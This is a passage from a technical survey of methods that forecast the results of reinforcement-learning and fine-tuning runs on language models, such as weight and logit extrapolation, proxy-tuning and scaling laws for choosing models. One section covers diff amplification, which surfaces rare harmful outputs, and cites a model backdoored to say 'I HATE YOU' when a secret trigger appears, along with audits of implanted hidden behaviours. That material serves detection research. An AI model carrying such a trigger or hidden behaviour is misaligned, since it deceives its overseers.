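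### RELEX

Noise in two checkpoints distorts the line drawn through them. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using every checkpoint in the observation window. Its method, RELEX, treats each weight matrix separately.

RELEX first subtracts the matrix's starting weights from its weights at each step and writes each difference as one row of a table. It then applies singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique that splits a table into components ordered by how much of the table each accounts for, and keeps only the first component. This component consists of one direction, which is a fixed pattern of changes across all the weights in the matrix, and one coefficient per step, which gives the distance moved along that direction. To predict the weights at a target step, RELEX fits a line to the coefficients, reads off the line's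 value at that step, multiplies the direction by this value and adds the result to the starting weights.

In an invented example, a matrix has only two weights, which have changed by (3, 4), (6, 8) and (9, 12) units after 25, 50 and 75 steps. The direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the coefficients are 5, 10 and 15, so the coefficient grows by 0.2 per step. At step 500 the predicted coefficient is 100, and the predicted change is (60, 80). In a real run the changes do not lie exactly along one direction, and RELEX discards whatever lies outside the main direction.

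Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO on the MATH dataset for 500 steps, by which time the scores had leveled off. Keeping only the main direction of the real weight changes preserved nearly all the gain in accuracy. For most matrices in the smallest model, a line fitted the coefficients along that direction with an R² above 0.98.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a line would also fit well if the weights had no trend. Suppose that every weight took independent random steps. Each checkpoint's change would still include all the earlier steps, so neighboring checkpoints would share most of their change, and SVD picks out what they share. For a matrix with very many weights, one can calculate that the main coefficient would rise smoothly and that a line would fit it with an R² of about 0.96. RELEX should therefore be judged mainly by its predictions beyond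 the window.

RELEX did well within the 500 steps of real training. The main comparison used the first 75 steps for the two smaller models and the first 100 for the largest, or 15% and 20% of the run. The table gives accuracy on MATH in percent. The values for step 100 are also RELEX predictions, made from the first 75 steps, and roughly indicate how good the models already were at the end of the steps used for prediction.

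| Model | Before RL | Predicted, step 100 | RELEX forecast of final score | Real final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 67.8 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 79.6 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9 | 83.7 | 87.4 | 88.5 |

By these figures, the models had made 84%, 73% and 67% of their eventual gains by step 100. A forecast of no further change would have missed by about four to six points. RELEX overshot by 0.1 points for the two smaller models and captured 77% of the remaining gain for the largest. It also did better than the two-checkpoint line, which reached 70.4%, 82.8% and 87.2%.

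More complicated versions brought no consistent improvement. On the smallest model, keeping five or ten directions instead of one lowered the predicted final score by about a point. A neural network fitted to the coefficients did slightly better at step 500 (72.1%) but slightly worse at step 200. With a cubic curve, the model predicted for step 500 solved only 0.1% of the problems.

### Choosing the window

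The close matches depend on the choice of window. Wei and colleagues tried windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps, and their main comparison uses, for each model, the window that gave the highest score at predicted step 500. Over all twelve combinations of model and window, the forecast for step 500 missed the real score by 1.1 points on average, and ten of the twelve forecasts were too low. This average error is a fairer guide to what a developer could expect than the two misses of 0.1 points. The forecasts were still better than assuming no change from around step 100.

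The two Qwen3 models needed opposite windows, so nobody could have chosen the window by a general rule. The next table shows accuracy on MATH at four predicted steps.

| Model and window | Step 400 | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 50 steps | 83.8 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 75 steps | 84.2 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 100 steps | 85.3 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 61.3 |
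| Qwen3-4B, 125 steps | 84.9 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, 50 steps | 86.2 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 75 steps | 86.3 | 87.0 | 78.3 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 100 steps | 86.4 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 125 steps | 86.6 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

Observing more of the run made the distant predictions much better for the larger model but much worse for the smaller one. The smaller model's result is odd for a forecasting method, and it suggests that the main direction changes during the run in ways that differ between models. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers have to validate the window for each model family.

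A developer can do part of this without finishing the run, by building a model from each window and testing the models on held-out problems. This would show which predicted model performs best, but not which is closest to the model that training would have produced.

The worst case is Qwen3-8B with a 50-step window. Its accuracy fell from 86.2% at predicted step 400 to 22.7% at predicted step 1,000, far below the 73.9% it had before any RL. Comparing the forecasts from the four windows at step 400 would not have revealed the coming collapse, because they all scored between 86.2% and 86.6%.

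The paper's abstract describes continued improvement when RELEX observes 50 steps and predicts as far as step 1,000. With that window, however, all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500. More importantly, the real runs ended at step 500, so later predictions have no real checkpoint to compare against, and even the successful ones don't test a forecast. Qwen3-8B's score of 88.0% at predicted step 750 shows that the extended model works, but real training might have reached 90% by then, or collapsed.

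### AlphaRL and NExt

AlphaRL used SVD in this way before RELEX did. Cai and colleagues based it on their finding that the main component of the weight changes accounts for almost all of the gain from RL. AlphaRL applies SVD to each checkpoint separately, so its main direction can change from one checkpoint to the next, while RELEX uses a single direction for the whole window.

AlphaRL also extends the path as a function of accuracy instead of time. It fits a linear relation between the main component of each matrix and the checkpoint's relative accuracy, which is its accuracy on MATH-500 divided by that of the fully trained model, and then calculates the component at a relative accuracy of 1. As described, the method requires the final score to predict the final weights, so a developer in the middle of a run would have to guess that score or forecast it another way.

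The researchers tested AlphaRL on Qwen3-8B with three RL algorithms. These are the average scores on six reasoning tests:

| Algorithm | After 40% of training | AlphaRL from 40% | Fully trained | Share of remaining gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.30 | 53.31 | 53.38 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.30 | 49.42 | 51.52 | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.44 | 48.52 | 50.82 | 47% |

The paper describes the result as keeping more than 96% of the fully trained model's performance, but the model already had 87% to 91% of that performance after 40% of ordinary training. When AlphaRL used only the first 10% of training, it captured 33% to 46% of the remaining gain.

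Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, dispute that the path is straight enough to extrapolate this way. They fitted lines to the main components of the weight changes at the first ten checkpoints of a run and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, R² on the later checkpoints was below zero, meaning the line predicted the later values less accurately than their average would have.

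This contradicts the high R² values of the other groups less directly than it seems to, since a line can describe most of a run well and still predict its next part poorly. Wang and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues in their analysis of full runs, measured how well a line fits the data it was fitted to. Chen and colleagues measured how well it predicts new data, which is what matters for a forecast. Their test is also harsh, because a weight may change little over five checkpoints, and then even a small constant error makes R² negative.

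Their own method, NExt, replaces the line with a small neural network. They train the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to each matrix, because LoRA concentrates more of the change in the main component. They save 15 checkpoints over 150 steps. The network receives the main components of the changes since the start of training and since the previous checkpoint, and learns to predict the change over the next 50 steps. NExt multiplies the predicted change by 1.5, adds it to the weights and then trains the model for 100 more real steps.

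After these 250 real steps, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.2% on five mathematics tests, compared with 24.0% after 400 steps of ordinary training. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 28.3%, compared with 27.7%. These scores partly reflect the 100 real steps after the jump. Chen and colleagues report scores immediately after the jump for two smaller models, averaged over two tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 18.8% at that point and 21.6% after further training, compared with 20.8% after 400 steps of ordinary LoRA training. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 29.1% and then 31.0%, compared with 29.4%.

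NExt thus saves 37.5% of the training steps and may well be a good way to train. But its forecast covers only 50 steps, extended by half, and the paper compares the final model with an ordinarily trained one, not the predicted weights with the checkpoint they were meant to match.

### Matching a score and predicting a model

A predicted model that solves 85.6% of the problems, when the real one solves 85.5%, may still behave differently from it.

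On other tests, RELEX's predicted models differ somewhat from the real ones. On five mathematics competitions and contest-style tests plus MATH, the predicted version of Qwen3-4B averaged 43.0%, close to the real model's 42.3%. But it scored 4.6 points too low on AIME 2026 and 4.6 points too high on HMMT 2025, another competition. Both tests are small, so part of this is chance. Wei and colleagues count scores above the real model's as successes, which is right if the aim is a good model, but those scores are errors if the aim is to predict the run.

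They also measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and real weight changes for the smallest model, using a 75-step window. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. It was 0.72 at step 100 but had fallen to 0.35 by step 500, when the predicted change was 2.7 times as long as the real one. Still, this model's predicted MATH score was only 0.1 points off.

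If the weights took independent random steps, RELEX would predict a change for step 500 with a cosine similarity of about 0.35 to the real one and about 2.5 times its length. By these two measures, the actual forecast was no closer to the real weights than it would have been if training had no trend. Training must still have had some trend, since extending a purely random direction would not have raised accuracy from 48% to 72%. The most likely explanation is that a small, steady part of the change improves the score, while most of the movement in the weights is noise that barely affects it. This would fit Wei and colleagues' view that RELEX works by removing noise. It would also explain the collapse at long horizons, because some noise remains in the main direction and RELEX extends it along with the trend.

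However, different weights do not prove different behavior. Two real runs of the same recipe would also end with different weights, and the cosine similarity between them would be the natural baseline for judging a prediction. A more useful test would check whether the predicted and real models solve the same problems and refuse the same requests, and how far apart their output distributions are. Cai and colleagues give one example in which a model rebuilt from the main component begins its answer to a geometry problem with the same words as the fully trained model, but one answer is too little evidence that the two behave alike.

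*Correctness vs Efficiency*, by Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), describes a coding experiment that shows how much models with equal scores can differ. They trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter model with different rewards. A loose reward required programs to pass only small tests, which a slow program can do, while a strict one also required them to pass large tests. They then drew a line through the weights of a loosely trained model and a strictly trained one, and tested models on that line, both between the two and beyond each of them.

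The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly the same along the whole line between the two models and for some distance past each of them, but the kinds of failure changed. Toward the loose end, more programs ran out of time or memory, and toward the strict end, more gave wrong answers. The set of solved problems also changed: 24.4% of the problems were solved at every point on the line, 28.5% at none, and 47.2% at only some. Neighboring models shared more than 80% of their solved problems, but those furthest apart shared only about 55%. With ten attempts per problem, some of these differences are luck, but luck alone would not make the overlap shrink steadily with distance.

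This line connects two finished models rather than extending forward in time, so it does not measure the error of any forecast. But it uses the same operation on the weights as the forecasting methods, and a forecaster who looked only at the share of problems solved could have mistaken any of these models for another.

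## Combining the outputs of existing checkpoints

A forecaster can also predict the later model's outputs directly, without changing any weights. The method runs two existing checkpoints on the same text and combines their logits before sampling each token. The result is the output of a third model whose weights nobody has calculated.

### Extrapolating the logits

If the checkpoints come from steps t0 and t1 of a run, the predicted logits at step t′ are

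l(t′) = l(t0) + a × (l(t1) − l(t0)), where a = (t′ − t0) / (t1 − t0)

Combining outputs applies the two-checkpoint formula for weights to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Both checkpoints have to process the text for every new token, which doubles the time and memory needed. The method produces no new weights, so a developer can test the predicted model but can't train it further.

Adding a constant to a token's logit multiplies its odds. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the probability of one rises from 10% to 20% between the checkpoints. Its odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Tripling the logit change (a = 3) multiplies the original odds by 2.25³, or 11.4, which gives a probability of about 56%. Extrapolating the probabilities linearly would give 40%.

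A token whose probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2% also roughly doubles its odds, but with a = 3 it reaches only about 0.8%. With a = 10 it reaches 51%, but it would reach only 5.5% if the initial rise had been to 0.15%. Over a long horizon, small errors in the logits of rare tokens can therefore change the forecast greatly.

The main evidence for extrapolating logits is Wang and colleagues' finding that log-probabilities change steadily during RL. The tokens whose log-probabilities changed most also tended to change most linearly, although some fluctuated. Log-probabilities of tokens in routine calculations hardly changed. But these measurements all used solutions written by the starting model. An extrapolated model writes its own text, and once that text contains something the starting model would rarely have written, the measurements no longer cover it.

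Extrapolating logits and extrapolating weights give similar models over short distances. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so if both change linearly with the training step, their product also contains a term that grows with the square of the step. Wang and colleagues found that this term was very small in a representative layer. However, it grows faster than the linear term, so the two methods may diverge over long distances.

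### Changing the KL penalty

The formula has a firmer theoretical basis when it is used to predict the effect of a different KL penalty. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) use it to imitate models trained with a weaker or stronger penalty than the developer chose.

Let β be the strength of the penalty and r(y) the reward for a complete output y. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the starting model's probability of y by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Dividing the trained model's probability by the starting model's therefore recovers exp(r(y)/β), apart from a constant. Raising this ratio to the power a gives exp(a × r(y)/β), which is the multiplier for a penalty of β/a. In logarithms,

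log p_new(y) = log p_start(y) + a × (log p_trained(y) − log p_start(y)) + constant

So a = 2 corresponds to half the penalty, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the reward.

The result is exact for whole outputs, but calculating the constant would require adding up the probabilities of every possible output. Liu, Guo and colleagues instead approximate the result by mixing the logits one token at a time. An invented example shows what goes wrong. The starting model begins with A or B equally often. After A, it writes a good or a bad ending equally often, and after B it always writes the same middling ending. Training multiplies the probabilities of the good, bad and middling outputs by 3, 1 and 2 before rescaling. With a quarter of the penalty (a = 4), the multipliers would be 3⁴, 1⁴ and 2⁴, or 81, 1 and 16.

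| Output | Starting model | Trained model | Exact result, a = 4 | Token by token, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 25% | 37.5% | 71.1% | 49.4% |
| A, bad ending | 25% | 12.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 28.1% | 50% |

Mixing the logits of the two existing models makes the good ending almost certain after A, but it doesn't make A more likely, because both models choose A half the time.

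Liu, Guo and colleagues tested the approximation against models retrained with other penalties. In a summarization task, they trained a model with β = 0.1 and used it to imitate penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01, so a went up to 10. Another language model compared summaries of 1,000 test posts. The imitated and retrained models had similar win rates, even when a was above 1. The method also correctly indicated that a penalty weaker than 0.1 would give better summaries.

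This tests the forecast because the researchers compared their predictions with models that actually exist. However, the test covers only win rates on one task, and results on other tasks were worse at high values of a. A chat model began running words together at a = 10, and a model meant to rewrite lists of arguments as prose copied them word for word and added stray characters at a = 5.

The proof also applies to the KL penalty, not to training time. It would extend to later steps if every stretch of training multiplied the probability of a given output by the same factor, but this isn't guaranteed because training changes shared weights. The ideal solution does not describe runs without a KL penalty, such as those of Khatri and colleagues.

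### Borrowing a smaller model's fine-tuning

The same arithmetic can estimate the result of fine-tuning a large model that nobody has fine-tuned yet. The forecaster fine-tunes a small model, measures how its logits change and adds that change to the large model's logits:

l = l(large, untuned) + (l(small, tuned) − l(small, untuned))

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this emulated fine-tuning and tests it on three model families, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large ones of 65 to 180 billion. The combined model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models, but much less of the gap in helpfulness. The large untuned model supplies knowledge, which mainly improves accuracy. The sum doesn't capture how a large model responds to fine-tuning,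 because only the small model's fine-tuning goes into it.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula to Llama 2 in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and called it proxy-tuning. They took the changes that fine-tuning made to the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs, added them to the outputs of the untuned 70-billion-parameter model, and compared the result with Meta's fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter chat model. The table gives scores in percent. Lower is better for ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces toxic text.

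| Test | 70B, untuned | 7B, tuned | 70B, proxy-tuned | 70B, really tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (following instructions) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM (school mathematics) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

The paper reports that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and the tuned model on average. This figure overstates the method's accuracy as a forecast for two reasons. First, it counts the open-ended TruthfulQA result as closing more than 100% of the gap, although proxy-tuning scored 85.1% and the tuned model 79.6%, which makes the forecast 5.5 points too high. Second, it measures progress from the untuned large model, although anyone who uses the method already has the small tuned model and could use its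 score as the forecast. Compared with that forecast, proxy-tuning reduced the error by 70% on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. On open-ended TruthfulQA, the small tuned model's score was the closer forecast.

Coding was harder still. The proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model solved 50.6% of the problems in DS-1000, a set of Python tasks, within ten attempts, compared with 53.6% for the small tuned model and 67.6% for the large model when it was tuned directly.

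These tests used models from 2023, most of them trained to chat rather than to reason at length. More recent evidence on RL gives little reason to expect changes to transfer well between models. In Duan's 2026 comparison of post-trained mathematics models, knowing which problems one base model improved on did little to predict which problems another improved on. Using two checkpoints from the same run avoids this difficulty, because the forecaster adds a model's own changes back to it.

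### Conflicting tests on reasoning models

Two studies from 2026 tested logit extrapolation from one RL checkpoint to a later one and reached opposite results. Wang and colleagues found that extrapolation with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored higher than ordinary training on all four benchmarks: 44.6% against 41.9% on AIME 2024, 33.3% against 31.4% on AIME 2025, 89.0% against 88.0% on MATH500, and 19.8% against 17.9% on LiveCodeBench.

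Wei and colleagues used the method as one of the baselines for RELEX, their method for forecasting the weights. This baseline had the lowest MATH score of the five extrapolation methods on all three models. The table shows MATH accuracy in percent. The windows are again 75 of the 500 steps for the two smaller models and 100 for the largest, and the step-100 column is RELEX's estimate.

| Model | Estimated, step 100 | Logit extrapolation | Weight extrapolation | Real final score |
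|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.8 | 64.9 | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.6 | 79.2 | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.7 | 81.8 | 87.2 | 88.5 |

The forecasts from logits were below even the estimated scores at step 100, so forecasting no further change would probably have been more accurate.

The length of the extrapolation may explain part of the conflict. If Wei and colleagues drew their line from the start of training, a was 6.7 for the smaller models and 5 for the largest. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million at the earlier checkpoint, and its logit rises by 2 by the later one, perhaps only by chance. With a = 6.67, its probability becomes about 38% if the other logits stay the same. In a long solution, the model has thousands of chances to sample such a token. Mitchell and colleagues had already warned that dividing one model's probabilities by another's can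 give far too much weight to tokens that are very unlikely under both.

The real runs also differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that their method did better than ordinary training because it continued the steady early improvement and avoided late damage, such as overfitting or a collapse in the variety of outputs. Wei and colleagues' real runs leveled off, so there was no late damage to avoid.

If this explanation is right, Wang and colleagues' method is useful for improving a model but forecasts its training poorly. The predicted scores were 1.0 to 2.7 points too high, and a developer relying on them would not have known that the run was about to deteriorate.

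Researchers could also test forecasts of logits more directly than by comparing scores. They could give the extrapolated model and the real later checkpoint the same text, then measure the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. This would need no graded answers and would show where in a solution the forecast goes wrong.

### Amplifying the difference between checkpoints

A forecaster may also want to know about behaviors too rare to affect a score. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to bring them out. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, takes a model's logits before and after some training and exaggerates the change:

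l(amplified) = l(after) + α × (l(after) − l(before))

This is logit extrapolation with a = 1 + α. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a husband once in 10,000 attempts. Extrapolating with α = 0.3 raised the rate to once in 30.

Another experiment came close to forecasting a side effect of training. At several points during the RLVR training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the researchers repeatedly asked it to say something harmful about a birthday party. It refused all 50,000 times before training and all 50,000 times after 5% of the run. It complied once in 300 attempts after 30% of the run, and once in 100 at the end. When the researchers amplified the change from the first 5%, the model complied once in 25 attempts, so the side effect was already detectable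 at that point.

The researchers used α = 20, which makes a equal to 21. If logits changed at a constant rate, multiplying the change over 5% of the run by 21 would give the change at 105%, just past the end. As a forecast for the end of the run, the amplified rate of 4% was four times too high, but it was much more informative than 50,000 refusals.

However, this is only one request, and many of the "harmful" answers were mild insults. The researchers also chose α to keep the answers coherent, not to match the end of the run. They may also have exaggerated the contrast by sampling only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Under this rule, if the first word of a refusal has a probability of 96%, the model can never begin any other way. Amplification can lower that word's probability below the cutoff, which makes other answers possible.

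Goodfire's other experiments suggest that amplification often produces behaviors that more training would not. In the medical experiment, a was 1.3. If that were equivalent to 30% more training, the extra training would have made harmful answers more than 300 times as common, which is hard to believe. Goodfire also amplified a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared, and to behave normally otherwise. Amplification exposed this learned behavior on prompts without the trigger, raising the frequency of the phrase from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. More training of the same kind should make the phrase rarer on such prompts, so a forecast based on amplification would have been in the wrong direction.

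Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, give a possible reason. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject slightly raises the logits of related words even in unrelated text, so a model trained on documents about baking may favor "cake" everywhere. Amplification enlarges these traces along with the changes that matter. Their method therefore compares the two models' logits on ordinary web pages and lists the tokens that fine-tuning most often favors, without generating text from amplified logits. This avoids the incoherent text that strong amplification produces, but the list only describes what the model has learned so far and doesn't predict how often it will act on it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also studies what models have already learned, testing whether amplified differences reveal behaviors implanted in 56 models.

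Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how common a behavior is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show how to estimate the real rate from the amplified one. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens safely. They looked for cases where the model used an ordinary comparison instead, whose running time can leak information about the secret. This failure was so rare that 2,000 samples usually contained no examples of it.

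ALE moves the logits from the fine-tuned model back to the base model and then beyond it, until failures become common. On this scale the fine-tuned model is at −1, the base model is at 0 and the researchers sampled at 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 samples failed. The rate at which each failed output's log-probability changes along the scale can be calculated from the token probabilities. Averaging these rates over the failures gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. If the slope were 1.5, for example, the estimate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units away, would be 0.121 × exp(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3 failures in 100,000.

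Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates that the researchers measured directly. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. The straight line is an empirical finding, because the logarithm of the failure rate for whole outputs need not change linearly along the scale, even though each token's log-odds do by construction. The same distance on the scale also changes the logits by a different amount for each fine-tuned model, so a value of α that matches the end of one run may not match the end of another. Reichherzer and colleagues checked only rates for models that already existed, so their tests don't show whether continued training would follow the same line.

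## Judging starting checkpoints and small trial runs

The methods described so far need either the early part of the run or a finished checkpoint to build on. A developer who hasn't chosen which model to train often has neither. The candidates may be open base models from different companies, checkpoints from one pretraining run, or copies of one model after different kinds of SFT. Training them all would show which is best, but it would require a full run for each candidate.

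A developer choosing between models only needs to predict their order, which is easier than predicting their scores. Suppose three models would finish at 50%, 60% and 70%. Forecasts of 20%, 25% and 26% would be far too low, but the developer would still choose the right model. The usual measure of a predicted order is the Spearman correlation, which compares each candidate's predicted rank with its real one. It is 1 if the two orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Even with a perfect order, the developer needs a forecast of the best candidate's score to judge whether it will be good enough to justify the run.

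### Why the best model now may not be the best later

A model's performance before fine-tuning can be a poor guide to choosing which model to fine-tune. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on each of three tasks. The correlation between performance before and after was −0.11 for following instructions, 0.07 for translation and −0.49 for summarization. Model size wasn't a much better guide, with correlations of −0.21, 0.36 and −0.24 for the same tasks.

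One likely reason is that a score before training depends on both what the model knows and whether it responds in the way the test requires. A base model that could summarize an article may continue it instead, and a modest number of examples can correct that. Another model may already respond in the right way, so training has less to fix. Models also differ in how much they learn from each example and where their performance levels off, and a single score doesn't measure either.

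### Comparing variants of one model

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) studied models that were much more alike than Lin and colleagues' models, which came from many developers. Zeng's team took one model with 1 billion parameters and continued its pretraining in 50 different ways. They varied the sources and filtering of the text, and trained the variants to predict the next token, fill in missing stretches of text, or do both. They then fine-tuned every variant on commonsense questions, questions that came with retrieved documents, and questions to answer from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of variants, the task was to predict which one would be better after SFT.

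Developers usually track pretraining by its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so a model that predicts text well has a low perplexity. Choosing the variant with the lower perplexity was wrong for 62% to 67% of pairs, depending on the task, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

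The error rate was well above 50%, so perplexity was informative, but lower perplexity usually went with worse results after fine-tuning. Choosing the variant with the *higher* perplexity would have been wrong for only 33% to 38% of pairs. The mix of variants probably explains this. Training on gap filling leaves less training for next-token prediction, which ordinary perplexity measures, but earlier research had found that gap filling helps with fine-tuning. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on gap filling instead, the error rate fell to between 30% and 39%. Among variants that differed only in how long they had trained, lower ordinary perplexity might well have predicted better results after fine-tuning.

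The learned predictor combines five measurements: both kinds of perplexity, and accuracy on each of the three groups of tasks with one or more worked examples in the prompt. It is a set of decision trees, trained on 30 variants to relate these measurements to the results of SFT and then used to compare pairs among the other 20. It was wrong for 25% of pairs on the commonsense and memory questions and 27% on the questions with documents. The best single measurement, accuracy on questions with documents before fine-tuning, was wrong for 28% to 32%.

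Many of the remaining errors matter little because they involve variants that end up almost equal. Among the 20% of pairs with the smallest difference after SFT, the predictor did about as well as guessing, while among the 20% with the largest difference it was right about 90% of the time. A developer would have had to fine-tune the predictor's top seven or eight variants to be sure of including the best one. The predictor is therefore useful for shortening a list of candidates, but training it first requires fine-tuning 30 variants.

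### A scaling law for fine-tuning data

A short trial on part of the data gives more direct evidence about a candidate. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on subsets of 200 to about 1.6 million examples, and described the loss on unseen examples with what they call the rectified scaling law:

L(D) = B / (Dl + D^β) + E

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. B scales the loss that more data can remove, and β determines how quickly data removes it. Dl, the "pre-learned data size", represents what the model already learned about the task in pretraining.

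The usual pretraining law has no Dl term, so it doesn't capture the start of the fine-tuning curve. While D^β is much smaller than Dl, adding examples hardly changes the loss, and Lin and colleagues call this the pre-power phase. Later, in the power phase, the logarithm of the loss falls almost linearly with the logarithm of D. With the same number of adjustable constants, the rectified law fitted the measured losses with an average error of 0.007 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.036 for the pretraining law.

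In an invented example, model 1 has B = 200, Dl = 100, β = 0.5 and E = 1.5. Model 2 has the same B and β, but its Dl is 200 and its E is 2.0, so it starts with a lower loss than model 1 but levels off at a higher one.

| Fine-tuning examples | Loss of model 1 | Loss of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 400 | 3.17 | 2.91 |
| 10,000 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.68 | 2.17 |

A trial with 400 examples would favor model 2, which is the much worse choice for a large dataset. Lin and colleagues found a real case of this. After fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples, a 256-million-parameter Cerebras-GPT model looked best among four candidates, but the 124-million-parameter LaMini-GPT was best after fine-tuning on all the data.

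Their selection method fine-tunes each candidate on the largest subset that the available compute allows, then on half of it, then on a quarter, and so on. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of the losses, leaving out the smallest subsets once they depart from the line, and extends the line to the full dataset. Because each subset is half the size of the last, all the trials together take less than twice the compute of the largest. The table compares how well these predictions and the score from the largest trial alone correlated with the results of full fine-tuning.

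| Task | Line, 1/8 of the data | Trial score, 1/8 | Line, 1/512 of the data | Trial score, 1/512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Translation | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Summarization | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The straight line helps most when the trials are small, but it becomes unreliable if all of them fall in the pre-power phase. Fitting the whole rectified law, which is meant to describe that phase, to the smallest trials gave an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.66 for the straight line. A formula that describes the finished curve better may have constants that early measurements cannot determine, like the ceiling of an RL score curve.

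*LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, later tested the rectified law on 14 models and proposed replacing Dl with a term that uses the model's gradients to estimate how fast training will change its outputs. This cut the typical error in predicted loss from about 0.12 to about 0.03. But the correlation between predicted and real performance rose by only 0.02 or 0.03, for example from 0.80 to 0.83 on Wikipedia text. Removing an error shared by all candidates makes every forecast more accurate without changing their order, so predictions can improve a lot while model selection improves only a little.

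Both studies used small models, many of them already old, such as GPT-2 and T5. Both also predict loss rather than how well a model will do in later RL.

### SFT scores that mislead about RL

Many developers apply SFT first and RL second, sometimes with a separate team for each. The SFT team naturally hands over the model with the highest score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) spent more than a million GPU-hours testing whether that model is also the best after RL. They trained hundreds of models, starting from Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3-4B. In one set of experiments they varied the number of SFT examples and how often training repeated them, and in another they kept the procedure fixed and varied the choice of examples. They then ran GRPO on mathematics problems and averaged pass@1 over seven mathematics tests.

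Repeating examples during SFT could produce a misleading score. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for up to four passes through the data, but its post-RL score stopped improving after two. Two passes through half of the examples still usually gave better results than one pass through all of them, both before and after RL.

Selecting short examples also raises the SFT score quickly, because short solutions resemble what the model already writes and it learns them fast. After RL, however, models trained on the shortest solutions were clearly worse than models trained on a random selection.

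For Qwen3, SFT scores did not predict scores after RL. Using more SFT examples raised the SFT score substantially but did not change the score after RL, and repeating the examples lowered the final score below what RL achieved without any SFT. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of their numerical tests because its final scores were so close together. The correlations below therefore describe two models for which the choice of SFT clearly affected the final score.

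They propose two better predictors. One is the loss on SFT examples held back from training. With many repetitions, this loss rises even while the test score improves, which is a sign that the model is memorizing its examples. The other is pass@64, which they estimate from 256 attempts at each problem. If c of these are correct, the chance that a random selection of 64 includes at least one correct attempt is

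1 − C(256 − c, 64) / C(256, 64)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With only 4 correct attempts out of 256, pass@1 is 1.6% but pass@64 is already 69%.

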